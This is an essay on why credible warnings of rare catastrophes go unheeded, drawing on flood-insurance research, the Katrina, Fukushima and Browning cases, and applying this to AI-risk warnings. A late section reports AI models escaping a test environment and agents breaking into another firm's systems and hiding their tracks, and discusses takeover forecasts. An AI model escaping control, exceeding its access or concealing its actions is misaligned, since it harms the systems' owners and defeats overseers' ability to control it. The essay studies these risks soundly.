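# Why credible warnings of low-probability catastrophe go unheeded, applied to AI risk

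## Low-probability disasters and the choice to protect against them

A low-probability catastrophe is an event that is unlikely in any one year but would cause very large losses, such as a major flood or earthquake. People who live with such a hazard often know about it and can often buy protection at a moderate price, yet most do not. Economists and psychologists have studied this choice since the 1970s, mostly through insurance, because insurers and governments record who buys it.

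Flooding in the United States is the best-documented case. Standard home insurance there excludes flood damage, and in 1968 Congress set up the National Flood Insurance Program to make separate cover available and affordable. Policyholders now pay the programme about $4.6 billion a year for some 4.55 million policies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA Review Council Recommendations for the National Flood Insurance Program* (2026). That is roughly $1,000 a policy, and many owners still pay less than their risk would justify. Yet 86% of high-risk properties had no policy from the programme, according to the Government Accountability Office's *Flood Insurance* (October 2026).

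### Protecting, believing and worrying

Insurance is one kind of protective investment, which is the money or effort someone spends, or the benefit they forgo, beforehand to prevent, reduce or insure a loss. Raising a house on piles reduces flood damage. Leaving a riverbank unbuilt prevents the damage but gives up the houses that could have stood there. Insurance only changes who pays for the damage. The physical measures can save much more money than they cost. Horn (2026) told Congress in *Mitigation and Multiple Loss Properties* about a 2019 study in which each dollar of federal grants for such work saved society about $6. The usual measure in this field is take-up, the share of those at risk who buy a given form of protection.

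To heed a warning is to make a protective investment because of it. People can believe a warning, or worry about it, without heeding it. In *Insuring against catastrophic risks*, Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,041 Dutch homeowners. The homeowners imagined a €240,000 house that a flood would damage by €60,000, and gave the most they would pay for insurance at nine flood probabilities. Those who worried more about flooding were willing to start paying at lower probabilities, but worry did not raise the highest price they would pay. Worry seems to affect whether a risk exceeds a person's threshold of concern, the probability below which they treat it as zero, but not how much they value protection once it does. The choices were hypothetical, so real spending could differ.

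People also protect themselves without heeding any warning. Federal law makes flood insurance a condition of many mortgages, and GAO found that this requirement is the main reason Americans buy it. Owning a policy is therefore weak evidence that someone heeded a warning.

### When protection is worth its price

Whether a person *should* buy is a separate question, and a simple rule gives a first answer. Someone who protects pays a cost C every year for certain. Someone who does not protect pays nothing in most years, but with probability p suffers a loss L that protection would have averted, which comes to p × L a year on average. Protection is the cheaper course when C is smaller than p × L or, rearranged, when

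p > C / L.

This is the cost–loss rule. L is only the part of the loss that the protection would avert, which matters for insurance policies that pay out less than the full damage.

Bradt (2019), in *Comparing the Effects of Behaviorally-Informed Interventions on Flood Insurance Demand*, gave survey respondents the example of a $300,000 coastal house with a 1% chance each year of a flood that does $75,000 of damage. The expected loss is 0.01 × $75,000, or $750 a year. At a premium of $500, the premium divided by the damage (C / L) is about 0.67%, which is below the 1% risk, so the owner should buy insurance. At $1,500, the ratio is 2%, and judging by averages alone, the owner should not.

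Few people care only about averages, however. Losing $75,000 at once hurts most households more than losing $750 a hundred times, and economists call a person with such preferences risk-averse. A formula that Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738 puts a number on it. Bernoulli assumed that losing a given fraction of one's wealth hurts equally at every level of wealth, so that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth, W. The highest premium P worth paying for full cover on this house then solves

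ln(W − P) = 0.99 × ln(W) + 0.01 × ln(W − 75,000).

An owner with $300,000 in total wealth should pay up to about $862 a year. An owner with $100,000 should pay up to about $1,377, nearly twice the expected loss, because the same flood would take three quarters of that household's wealth.

If the second household instead faces a 10% chance of losing $7,500, its expected loss is again $750, but the formula puts the most it should pay for insurance at only $777. In theory, then, people should be keenest to insure against rare, ruinous losses. The economist Kenneth Arrow made this point in the foreword to *Disaster Insurance Protection* (Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues, 1978) and observed that buyers tend to do the opposite. They like health policies that cover the first small bills and show little interest in cover for enormous ones.

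### Good reasons not to buy

By the same arithmetic, refusing insurance is sometimes sensible. An insurer has to recover its running costs and hold capital against a bad year, and if the premium reaches several times the expected loss, even a cautious owner may do better to go uninsured. A large deductible, the part of a loss that the owner must bear before the insurer pays anything, can also make insurance less worthwhile. High deductibles are one explanation for weak demand in California. United Policyholders' *Earthquake policyholders scarce despite quake risk* includes the comment that earthquake cover "remains a hard purchase because the deductible is so high". If the policy on Bradt's imaginary house had a $45,000 deductible, it would cover only $30,000 of the $75,000 loss, and the break-even premium would fall from $750 to $300.

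Some households don't have the cash for flood insurance, even though Bernoulli's formula implies that poorer owners gain the most from it. According to experts in ABC News' *Millions who need flood insurance the most don’t have it* (2026), areas with high flood risk and few policies tend to be poorer. Ronald Conley of eastern Kentucky, one of the uninsured people in that story, lost the use of his home to a flood in July 2022. A second flood set back his repairs in 2025, and he moved back only in September 2026. Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reported that the average cost of a flood policy for a single-family home rose 82% between 2009 and 2023, while the number of active policies fell by about 16%. Higher prices may have led some owners to drop their policies, but these figures don't show how many.

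Expected aid is another reason people go without insurance. Berger, Kousky and Zeckhauser (2008) point out in *Obstacles to Clear Thinking about Natural Disasters* that the US government has shown it cannot withhold relief after a disaster, whatever the victims did or failed to do beforehand. An owner who counts on that relief has less reason to buy insurance. But federal disaster assistance averaged only $3,500 per homeowner over the past decade, compared with $88,700 per claim under the flood programme, according to GAO's *As Flood Risks Increase, Most Americans Still Don't Have Insurance for It*. The comparison is rough because the two averages cover different households with different damage. Even so, anyone who skips insurance because they expect aid to cover their losses is probably mistaken.

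An owner may also doubt that the insurer will pay. If Bradt's homeowner thinks a claim has only an 80% chance of success, the break-even premium drops from $750 to $600. Risk-averse owners should still pay more than that. By Bernoulli's formula, the most an owner should pay falls from about $862 to $689 for the owner with $300,000, and from about $1,377 to $1,096 for the one with $100,000.

In *Flood Underinsurance*, Amornsiripanitch, Biswas and colleagues (2024) tried to set price aside by looking only at single-family homes whose premium would be no higher than their expected flood loss, a price at which any risk-averse owner should insure fully. Of about 2.2 million such homes, 88% were underinsured, with an average of $7,208 a year in expected losses left uncovered. Some owners could not have bought more cover from the federal programme, since 23% of the underinsured already held its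 $250,000 maximum. But many had no policy at all, and when the researchers assumed that uninsured households would pay close to the highest price anyone nearby paid, between 70% and 92% of them would still have been better off insured.

The exact numbers are uncertain because the expected losses come from a flood model and the premiums for uninsured homes are estimated from their neighbours' policies. Selecting homes where modelled damage exceeds the premium also selects homes where the model overestimates damage, so the true share of owners who go without insurance that costs less than their expected losses is probably lower. It would have to be much lower to resolve the puzzle. Price cannot be the main obstacle for this group, so the remaining explanations are lack of cash, mistaken beliefs, and how people handle small probabilities.

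### How many people buy

The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) maps the areas with at least a 1% chance of flooding each year, and the mortgage requirement applies only there. GAO estimates that 43% of properties in these areas have flood insurance, compared with 2% outside them.

The 2% figure partly reflects a lack of warning. About 13 million high-risk properties lie outside the mapped zones, largely because the maps leave out flooding from heavy rain. Their owners have had no official warning, or have had something close to an official all-clear. The figure for the mapped zones is better evidence that warnings go unheeded, because more than half of the owners there have no flood insurance even though they have an official warning and many are legally required to buy it.

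Hurricane Harvey caused $85 billion of flood damage in the United States in 2017, and Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues report that only 17% of homeowners in the devastated area had flood insurance. For Hurricane Florence, a year later, they give an estimate of 15% among those who suffered damage.

Few California homeowners buy earthquake cover, which is voluntary. In 2025, 15.24% of homeowners policies in the state included it, at an average premium of $1,440, according to the California Department of Insurance's *Earthquake Premium and Policy Count Data Call*. The share was 12.48% across all residential policies, including those of renters and condominium owners. Both figures are shares of existing policies, so they exclude uninsured homes.

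In Britain, by contrast, flood cover is close to universal among homeowners. Flood Re's *Insurance Penetration holding in 2025, with 80% of households insured* (2025) reports an April 2025 survey of 2,093 people in which 95% of owner-occupiers had home insurance, and British home policies normally include flood damage. (Flood Re is a reinsurance scheme that keeps cover affordable for flood-prone homes.) Low take-up is therefore not a fixed human response to flood risk, and any explanation of the American figures has to be consistent with the British one.

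### Kunreuther's research programme and the six biases

Much of what researchers know about this subject goes back to the economist Howard Kunreuther. He began to study disasters after the Alaska earthquake of 1964 and moved to the Wharton School of the University of Pennsylvania in 1972, according to Penn Almanac's *Howard Kunreuther* (2023). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who met him in 1972, recalled in The Regulatory Review's *The First Modern Behavioral Economist* (2024) that Kunreuther was already asking how people respond to unlikely events with large consequences, both before and after they happen, which became the main question of his career.

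In July 1973 Kunreuther's team began the study that became *Disaster Insurance Protection*, prompted by low demand for flood insurance that the federal government subsidised heavily. In 1974 interviewers visited 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas of 13 states and 1,006 in earthquake-prone parts of California. The team chose the sample so that half had insurance and half did not, to show how buyers differ from non-buyers, so it can't be used to measure take-up. The timing helped this comparison. Most uninsured owners knew they could buy cover because Tropical Storm Agnes and the San Fernando earthquake were recent, and most insured owners had bought it by choice because Congress had only just made flood insurance compulsory for many borrowers.

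The team ran laboratory experiments alongside the interviews and compared two models of the decision to insure. In the standard economic model, people weigh probabilities, losses and premiums, as in the calculations above. In the sequential model, they consider insurance only after they come to see the hazard as a problem. Arrow thought the results counted against the standard model and that the problem was cognitive, because people's sensitivity to a risk "goes down too rapidly as probability decreases". George Bernstein, who had run the federal flood programme in its first years, concluded in his introduction to the book that few people will buy hazard insurance unless something compels them.

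Almost twenty years later, the researchers thought their findings still held. According to the National Science Foundation's *U.S. Still Plagued by Low Rates of Disaster Insurance Coverage* (1997), most people were reluctant to buy insurance because they believed disasters would not happen to them, and the price of coverage and the perceived likelihood of a disaster had little effect on their decision.

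Not everyone undervalues rare losses, though. Bradt notes that experiments repeatedly find that some people ignore a low-probability flood altogether, while others will pay more than the expected loss for protection. How the choice is presented also matters a lot. In a ten-round game that Kunreuther, Botzen and colleagues describe, 1,346 Floridians imagined owning a house with a 1-in-25 chance of hurricane damage in each round, and could insure it for a premium at or below the expected loss. Only 6% never bought insurance. A 1-in-25 risk is high compared with real disasters, and people may choose differently in a game than with their household budget. But most players bought insurance at least once when they saw the probability, damage and premium together, which homeowners almost never do.

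Meyer and Kunreuther (2017), in *The Ostrich Paradox*, gathered the psychological findings of the intervening decades into a list of six biases that lead people and organisations to underinvest in protection:

- **Myopia:** planning over too short a horizon, so that the upfront cost of protection looms larger than its later benefits.
- **Amnesia:** forgetting the lessons of past disasters too quickly.
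- **Optimism:** underestimating the chance that a future hazard will cause losses.
- **Inertia:** keeping to the status quo, or to whatever happens by default, when the benefits of protection are uncertain.
- **Simplification:** attending to only a few of the facts that bear on the choice.
- **Herding:** copying the choices that other people visibly make.

The list of six biases is a taxonomy, not a single theory, and its categories overlap. Kunreuther and Meyer (2020), in *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*, classify as optimism both a deliberate calculation that underestimates the odds and a snap judgement that the odds are too low to think about. Having six biases to choose from also makes it easy to find one, after the fact, that fits almost any failure to prepare. The biases' value as explanations depends on experiments that isolate one mechanism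 at a time, and on whether a remedy aimed at that mechanism changes what people buy.

Some leading AI researchers and the heads of several frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now also warn of catastrophe. They fear that AI could cause mass death or a comparable loss, through misuse or through systems that escape human control. If governments and companies are doing less than the warnings deserve, part of the reason may be the same habits of mind that lead people not to insure their houses against floods. But flood maps are based on long records of past floods, and no comparable record exists for AI. It remains an open question whether the warnings about AI are credible, whether they have been neglected, and whether the same habits would explain that neglect.

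## What makes a warning credible before the outcome is known

A warning is credible if the evidence available at the time justified taking it seriously. The outcome is a poor guide to credibility, because a crank can guess right, and an expert who correctly puts the chance of a disaster at 2% will usually see no disaster.

### The selection problem

Most of the ignored warnings that people remember came true. *Warnings* (2017), by the former White House counter-terrorism adviser Richard Clarke and the business-intelligence executive R.P. Eddy, is largely a collection of such warnings. Its cases include Hurricane Katrina, the Fukushima nuclear accident and the 2008 financial crisis, according to a review in The Washington Times (2017). Clarke and Eddy call the experts who foresaw these events Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed.

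Cases in which an ignored warning came true cannot show that warnings in general deserve more weight. Suppose experts give 1,000 warnings, each of a disaster with a 2% chance of happening, and officials ignore them all. About 20 of the disasters happen. Journalists and inquiries reconstruct those 20 in detail, and almost everyone forgets the other 980 warnings. Someone who reads the 20 histories will think that ignored warnings usually come true, when only one in 50 did. Reading more histories of this kind would not correct the mistake, because they too would cover only disasters that happened.

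The officials may still have been wrong to do nothing. If each precaution costs $1 million and would avert a $100 million loss, the cost–loss rule favours acting on any probability above 1%. At a 2% chance of disaster, heeding all 1,000 warnings would cost $1 billion and avert about $2 billion in losses, even though 980 of the precautions would look like a waste of money. At 0.5%, the same spending would avert only $500 million. The right policy therefore depends on how likely the disasters were, which can't be worked out from a list of only the ones that happened.

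If forecasters are well calibrated, events they give a 2% chance happen one time in 50, so a quiet year is very weak evidence against them. Suppose a town thinks this year's risk is equally likely to be 2%, as its engineer warns, or 0.02%, as a critic says. A quiet year has a 98% chance if the engineer is right and a 99.98% chance if the critic is. By Bayes' rule, which weighs each estimate by the probability it gave to what happened, the town's confidence in the engineer should fall from 50% to 49.5%. Fifty quiet years would lower it to about 27%, while a disaster in the first year would raise it to 99%.

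*The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf* illustrates this with villagers who find no wolf, call the boy an alarmist and stay in bed on the night the wolf comes. A reader fairly objects in a comment that a boy who says every day that a wolf might come that evening is describing a standing risk, and villagers who panic have misunderstood him. But if he shouts that the wolf is in the village whenever he thinks the chance is above 5%, he is more like an oversensitive car alarm, and people understandably stop listening.

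### Tests that do not need the outcome

A warning is more credible in advance if it includes a mechanism, meaning an account of how the disaster would happen that is specific enough for an observation to contradict it. It is also more credible if the person giving it has worked on that mechanism, rather than on something that only sounds close to it, and if other people can check the evidence and have done so. It also helps to know how the person's earlier forecasts turned out, including the ones they no longer mention, and whether they gain money or standing if people believe them. Other experts' opinions are most useful when they reached them separately.

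Clarke and Eddy offer a longer list, which they call the Cassandra coefficient. It has four components: the warning, the decision-makers, the possible Cassandra and the critics. The user considers 24 factors and scores each component high, medium, low or absent. *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes* (Garber, 2017) explains that this is a guide to judgement rather than a formula. The factors it lists include "initial occurrence syndrome" (the event has never happened before), diffusion of responsibility among officials, and an off-putting personality in the person giving the warning.

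Many of these factors explain why people would ignore a true warning, but they apply equally to false warnings. For example, a Martian invasion has never happened, no official is responsible for preventing one, and the people who expect one may be unpleasant to deal with.

The factors that concern the evidence are more useful. In an interview with Big Think, Clarke describes Cassandras as recognised experts who rely on data, usually from a programme they run, and have typically never predicted a disaster before. Clarke also asks whether critics say the data are wrong or reject the warning out of hand. In MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke adds that a sound Cassandra gives the data to other experts and invites them to look for errors.

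Two of Clarke's criteria are hard to reconcile with the ordinary tests of credibility. One requires that the person has never predicted a disaster before. This screens out people who predict one every year, but it also leaves no forecasting record to examine. The other favors experts who see what their colleagues miss. Such experts exist, but a lone expert who contradicts the whole field is more often wrong than early. Clarke's book can't show how rare the exceptions are because it is built around them.

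Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2018) applied the coefficient to the warnings about Bernard Madoff's enormous investment fraud. The reviewer scored the warning low, the decision-makers moderate, the Cassandra high and the critics low, and concluded that the book's advice would have given those warnings somewhat low priority. The reviewer also tried other cases, including al Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s, and got a "maybe" each time. One reader's scores are weak evidence, but the reviewer is a professional investor and reports that correct warnings about companies look much like mistaken ones.

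### Three warnings with known outcomes

In July 2004 about 300 officials met in Baton Rouge, Louisiana, to plan for an imaginary storm called Hurricane Pam. The contractor, a company called IEM, had modelled a slow, strong Category 3 hurricane that put 10 to 20 feet of water into New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina hit the city 13 months later, before the planning was complete. Beriwal (2006), in *Preparing for a Catastrophe*, compared the projections with the damage for a Senate committee:

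| Consequence in Louisiana | Projected for Pam | Reported after Katrina, January 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings destroyed | 233,986 | 250,000 |
| People without electricity | 786,359 | 881,400 |
| Debris | 12.5 million tons | 22 million tons |
| Share who left before landfall | 36% | 80–90% |
| Deaths | 61,290 | about 1,100, with over 3,000 people missing |

Beriwal was IEM's president and had reason to present the exercise favorably. Still, the exercise does well on most of the tests. The mechanism was storm surge, which engineers understand, and officials from more than 15 federal agencies could question the assumptions. The exercise gave no probability because it was meant to work out what a storm would do if one came. According to the Sun Journal, the designers aimed for a "worst-case but plausible storm".

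The large error was the projected death toll, which was far too high. Beriwal credits the evacuation for the lower toll, but it can explain only part of the gap. If deaths rise in proportion to the number of people who stay behind, an evacuation of 80–90% would have cut the projection to between about 9,600 and 19,200. That is still at least twice the real toll, even if everyone then missing had died. Katrina also moved faster than the imaginary storm, which would have reduced the surge. A warning can be badly wrong about a number and still deserve weight. This one was right about what officials most needed to know, that the city would flood and hundreds of thousands of people would lose their homes.

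The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) ignored a warning from inside the company about its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. In 2002 TEPCO had estimated that the highest tsunami the plant would face was 5.7 metres. In 2008 its analysts tried two other assumptions, one based on a government research body's conclusion that a magnitude 8.2 earthquake could strike anywhere along the Japan Trench, and the other on a model of a tsunami that hit the region in 869. The new estimates reached 10.2 metres at the shore and 15.7 metres where water ran up the slope. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant to 15.5 metres, and three reactor cores melted.

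The near-perfect match was partly luck, since the magnitude 9.0 earthquake in 2011 released far more energy than the analysts had assumed. The warning deserved weight anyway because it rested on a published assessment, a physical model and sand that an ancient tsunami had left inland, and because the people who produced it worked for a company that stood to lose money if the warning was right.

TEPCO gave three reasons for waiting, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). No magnitude 8 earthquake had been recorded off Fukushima, neither the civil engineers' society nor government agencies thought a large tsunami source lay there, and researchers had not yet established where the tsunami of 869 began. The company asked for a review that would take about three years. The Council's committee found the lack of urgency "puzzling",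 partly because TEPCO was also spending money on earthquake protection. TEPCO could have raised the backup generators or sealed doorways while it waited for the review, though the committee accepted that such steps might not have been enough.

A 2007 paper by TEPCO's researchers gave a roughly 10% chance, on the most conservative assumptions, that a tsunami would test or overrun the plant's defences within 50 years, according to a Reuters report reproduced in Hot Air's *Japanese company knew tsunami could wreck nuke plant* (2011). That is about 0.21% a year. A court later put the damages at 13 trillion yen, and 0.21% of that is about 27 billion yen. If the risk was that high and a breach would have led to the same accident, any measure sure to prevent it was worth up to 27 billion yen a year, which is probably much more than sealed doorways cost.

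Japanese authorities still disagree about whether the warning was good enough. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (National Diet of Japan, 2012) found that the direct causes of the accident "were all foreseeable". In 2022 a Tokyo court found the government assessment scientifically credible and ordered former executives to pay the 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court reversed that judgment in 2025 and held that the tsunami was not foreseeable (JURIST, *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*). According to Nuclear Engineering International, the presiding judge thought TEPCO should have respected the assessment but did not think it gave a sufficient basis for rapid construction work. These rulings concern legal liability, which is a stricter standard than credibility, so a warning could justify moving a generator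 even if it did not justify holding executives liable for failing to move it.

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, predicted a 50% chance of a magnitude 6.5 to 7.5 earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, on 2–3 December 1990, give or take two days. Nearly all seismologists rejected the prediction, but Missouri homeowners spent almost $22 million on earthquake insurance. The insurer State Farm received about 2,000 applications a day in the state before the date and about 50 a day after it passed. No earthquake of magnitude 6 or greater struck anywhere on Earth between 25 November and 10 December.

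*Responses to Iben Browning's Prediction of a 1990 New Madrid, Missouri, Earthquake* (Spence, Herrmann and colleagues, 1993) shows that anyone could have seen the prediction's weakness beforehand. (Two of the four authors had opposed Browning publicly, but readers can check their calculations.) Browning did propose a mechanism, in which unusually strong tidal forces would set off a fault that was already under strain. But the tidal load expected in December 1990 was only 1.006 times a peak in 1982 and 0.993 times one in 1964, and no significant earthquake had followed either. The extra stress was smaller than ordinary changes in air pressure often cause.

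Browning's 50% probability was also far above the base rate, the frequency of such events in general. The chance of a magnitude 7 earthquake there in any two-day period was about 1 in 60,000, or 1 in 24,000 for his full five-day window. Smaller earthquakes are more common, so the chance for the whole predicted range would be somewhat higher. To justify 50%, Browning needed evidence thousands of times more likely to appear before an earthquake than at other times. The tide he relied on had also occurred in 1964 and 1982 without harm, so it was not evidence of that strength.

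Browning persuaded people with his claimed forecasting record. He said he had predicted the 1989 San Francisco earthquake, the eruption of Mount St. Helens and several other disasters, and David Stewart, who directed an earthquake centre at a Missouri university, vouched for these successes. An advertisement offered a videotaped interview about the prediction for up to $99. Successful predictions are weak evidence of skill unless the failed ones are also counted. The national council that evaluates earthquake predictions had received about 300 since 1977, and if each had a 1% chance of coming true by luck, there was a 95% chance that at least one would.

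Seismologists gave the same region an even chance of a magnitude 6 or greater earthquake within 15 to 30 years. That warning was a reasonable basis for considering insurance in 1989 or 1991, but people rushed to buy it only when somebody predicted an earthquake on a specific day.

These cases suggest that some tests are easier to fake than others. All three warnings proposed a mechanism, and only Browning's came with a boastful track record. The clearest difference is that Browning's evidence failed when others checked it, whereas TEPCO asked for more study without finding an error in its own analysts' figures. Expert agreement was decisive against Browning, but it would also have counted somewhat against the Fukushima estimate. These three cases can't validate any test, because they were chosen with their outcomes already known, as Clarke and Eddy's were.

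### The record of AI warnings

Warnings about AI predate the AI industry. According to ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Alan Turing predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener gave a similar warning less than a decade later.

Clarke and Eddy devoted a chapter to AI in 2017 and presented the theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky as a possible Cassandra. Clarke at first thought people could simply unplug a misbehaving computer. Eddy persuaded him otherwise by pointing out that Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried, though Clarke told Big Think that they were "not the experts in AI". As Clarke and Eddy summarise it, Yudkowsky argued that software able to improve itself could quickly surpass human intelligence, seize whatever connects to the internet and pursue goals that had no place for people. He thought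 this might be five years away or sixty. His argument described a mechanism, but no such software existed, so nobody could collect the kind of data that Clarke's other experts relied on. The book also stated that nearly every expert expected such an "intelligence explosion" within 70 years, but Bayesian Investor puts the true share at less than half.

In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and hundreds of researchers signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gave no probability, date or mechanism, which is presumably why so many people could agree to it.

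The warnings of autumn 2026 are more specific. In September Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned publicly about the company's direction. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic engineer, then estimated at least a 10% chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) could become capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months unless companies gave safeguards more time. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that AI could go "very badly", according to ABC News' *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026), and wrote that development should be slower than it could be. In November Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according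 to Forbes Australia.

Of these people, only Hubinger gave a number. Their claims also differ in severity, since a machine takeover might not kill everyone, and control of the internet would be less serious than a takeover or extinction. Amodei's forecast applies only if companies don't add safeguards, so if they do and nothing happens, nobody will be able to tell whether it was right.

Surveys give more estimates, but these vary widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023, about one in seven of those invited. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance. When the question named loss of control as the cause, the median rose to 10%, even though one cause of extinction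 cannot be likelier than all causes together. Different respondents answered the two versions, but many seem to have given a rough figure on the spot rather than a settled opinion. The survey also predates the systems behind the 2026 warnings.

*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2023) describes a 2022 tournament in which 80 experts on various risks and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range political and economic questions, debated before giving their final forecasts. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%, a gap that months of debate barely narrowed.

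In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd was more bullish than most, but he had predicted that AI would score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026, and it reached 94% by September.

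These forecasts covered what AI can do and how much money it earns, and someone can be right about every benchmark but wrong about whether AI will kill anyone. People who gave disaster a low probability because they expected slow progress no longer have that reason, but the scores don't affect the argument that disaster is unlikely because humans will keep control of powerful systems.

Some of the evidence that was missing in 2017 now exists. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment. About 700 agents then broke into the systems of another AI firm, Hugging Face, and tried to hide their tracks. Two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigated and published reports. One step in the argument, that AI systems will pursue a goal by means their makers did not intend, has therefore passed a check that Browning's claim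 about tides failed. The later steps, that such systems will outmatch every human effort to stop them, remain untested.

Even the link that was tested can be interpreted in a less alarming way. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and inadvertently left a route to the internet, and that they could have shut the models down at any time had they been paying attention. She considers this poor security. Her objection is sound, but staff negligence is also a common way for a dangerous system to escape control.

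### Do the probabilities mean anything?

Ball (2026), in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, argues against the warnings on several grounds. Ball writes that Hubinger's 10% figure seems "plucked out of thin air, which is not how probabilities work". When asked how AI could cause extinction, Coxon cited the Hugging Face break-in, an example Ball could have given without inside knowledge. Ball thinks that working in the industry makes people less reliable judges of it, and that Geoffrey Hinton's Nobel Prize for work on neural networks does not make all of Hinton's claims sound. Ball also suggests that alarm can help sell AI, because a product that might end civilisation must be very powerful, and that it distracts from fraud, deepfakes and other harms that are already happening.

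Critics who say that AI risk estimates come out of thin air have a good point, since AI has no equivalent of the records behind a flood map. Waiting will not settle much either. Suppose Christiano's "high risk" means a 30% chance of AI takeover over three years, and a sceptic puts the chance at 1%. Someone who finds the two figures equally plausible today should still give Christiano's a 41% chance of having been right after three years without a takeover.

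The lack of a record is not evidence of safety. TEPCO's first excuse for waiting was that nobody had recorded a magnitude 8 earthquake off Fukushima. Geologists could partly fill that gap by studying sand left by ancient tsunamis and earthquakes on similar faults elsewhere. AI researchers have tests of present systems and a general argument about what more capable ones might do. This weaker evidence supports a wide range of probabilities better than any single figure, so Hubinger's 10% is best understood as one informed person's judgement.

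A wide range of probability estimates is enough for many decisions. A precaution that costs 0.1% of the loss it would avert is worth taking whether the risk is the superforecasters' 0.38% or Hubinger's 10%. One that costs 2% of the loss is worth taking at the AI experts' 3% but not at 0.38%, so the disagreement matters there. A well-known danger of this reasoning is that if the loss is human extinction, almost any invented probability seems to justify almost any expense. By the same reasoning, the earthquake council could have spent all its time on predictions like Browning's. A probability should therefore enter the calculation only after the warning behind it has passed some of the other tests.

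AI company chiefs are not very independent sources, because they gain if customers and investors think their products are immensely powerful, and calling for the whole industry to slow down harms them less than slowing down alone. However, Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, and Turing and Wiener gave their warnings before these companies existed, so those warnings cannot have been marketing for them. A subtler bias is that people who fear AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety, so safety researchers' alarm partly reflects who chose the work. The survey of AI researchers in general is less affected by this bias, though worried researchers may have been more likely to respond.

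Experts still disagree deeply. Sauvik Das, who studies AI and cybersecurity at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC News that shortages of computing power and good data limit what models can become, and that no one has offered a compelling account of how they would escape human control. Peter Slattery, a research scientist at MIT, gives the scenario credence but is unsure whether AI can improve itself in the rapid cycle that such an escape would require. Experts disagree less about misuse. Das considers it "more plausible" that someone uses AI to make a biological weapon, which could also cause mass death.

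A divided field is very different from the nearly unanimous one that Browning faced. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that the sceptics are right and the risk is 0.1%, and a 25% chance that the risk is 10%, should act on a probability of 0.75 × 0.1% + 0.25 × 10%, or about 2.6%. Nearly all of that comes from the view they think is probably wrong. To bring the total below 0.2%, they would have to be about 99% sure that the sceptics are right, and current evidence does not support that much confidence.

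## Why small probabilities are treated as zero

The cost–loss rule and Bernoulli's formula both multiply a loss by its probability, so a large enough loss can justify protection at any probability. Many people seem to skip the multiplication when the probability is small.

### The threshold of concern

Robinson and Botzen (2018), in *The impact of regret and worry on the threshold level of concern*, follow Kunreuther in calling the threshold p* and assuming that people set it without thinking. People treat any risk they believe to be at or below p* as zero, so neither the size of the loss nor the price of protection affects their decision. A homeowner with a 2% threshold will ignore a 1% flood risk whether the damage would cost $7,500 or $75,000, and will turn down insurance at $500 or at $50. If new maps put the risk at 3%, the same owner will start comparing the price of insurance with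 the possible loss.

A person who ignores probabilities below a threshold can know the right figure, apply it to their own house, dread the flood and still do nothing. Owners who do nothing for other reasons may look the same from outside. Some underestimate the probability. If they take a 1% flood for a 0.01% flood, they may be doing the arithmetic properly with the wrong number, and the right number should change their decision. Optimists accept the 1% for the neighbourhood but think their own house will escape. Better maps won't persuade them, though a survey of the house might. Other owners don't much mind the loss, perhaps because they plan to demolish the house anyway, and they would refuse insurance even if a flood were likely.

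Researchers often confuse optimism with ignoring risks whose probability falls below a threshold. Kunreuther and Pauly (2001), in *Ignoring Disaster*, discuss the threshold under the heading "It Cannot Happen to Me", which sounds like optimism. Of Meyer and Kunreuther's six biases, simplification fits the threshold better, because the person considers only the probability. The same people may do both. Robinson and Botzen cite an earlier survey in which people who said the flood risk was below their threshold also gave lower estimates of the probability and the damage.

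People have to ignore risks below some threshold. *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior* (Kunreuther and Slovic, 1977) argues that people have a "finite reservoir of concern", and that anyone who attended to every remote danger would get nothing else done. Small probabilities are also hard to interpret. Kunreuther and Pauly describe an experiment in which people judged an imaginary chemical plant in New Jersey to be about equally safe whether the risk was 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, even though they were given the chance of dying in a car accident for comparison.

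### Likely small losses and unlikely large ones

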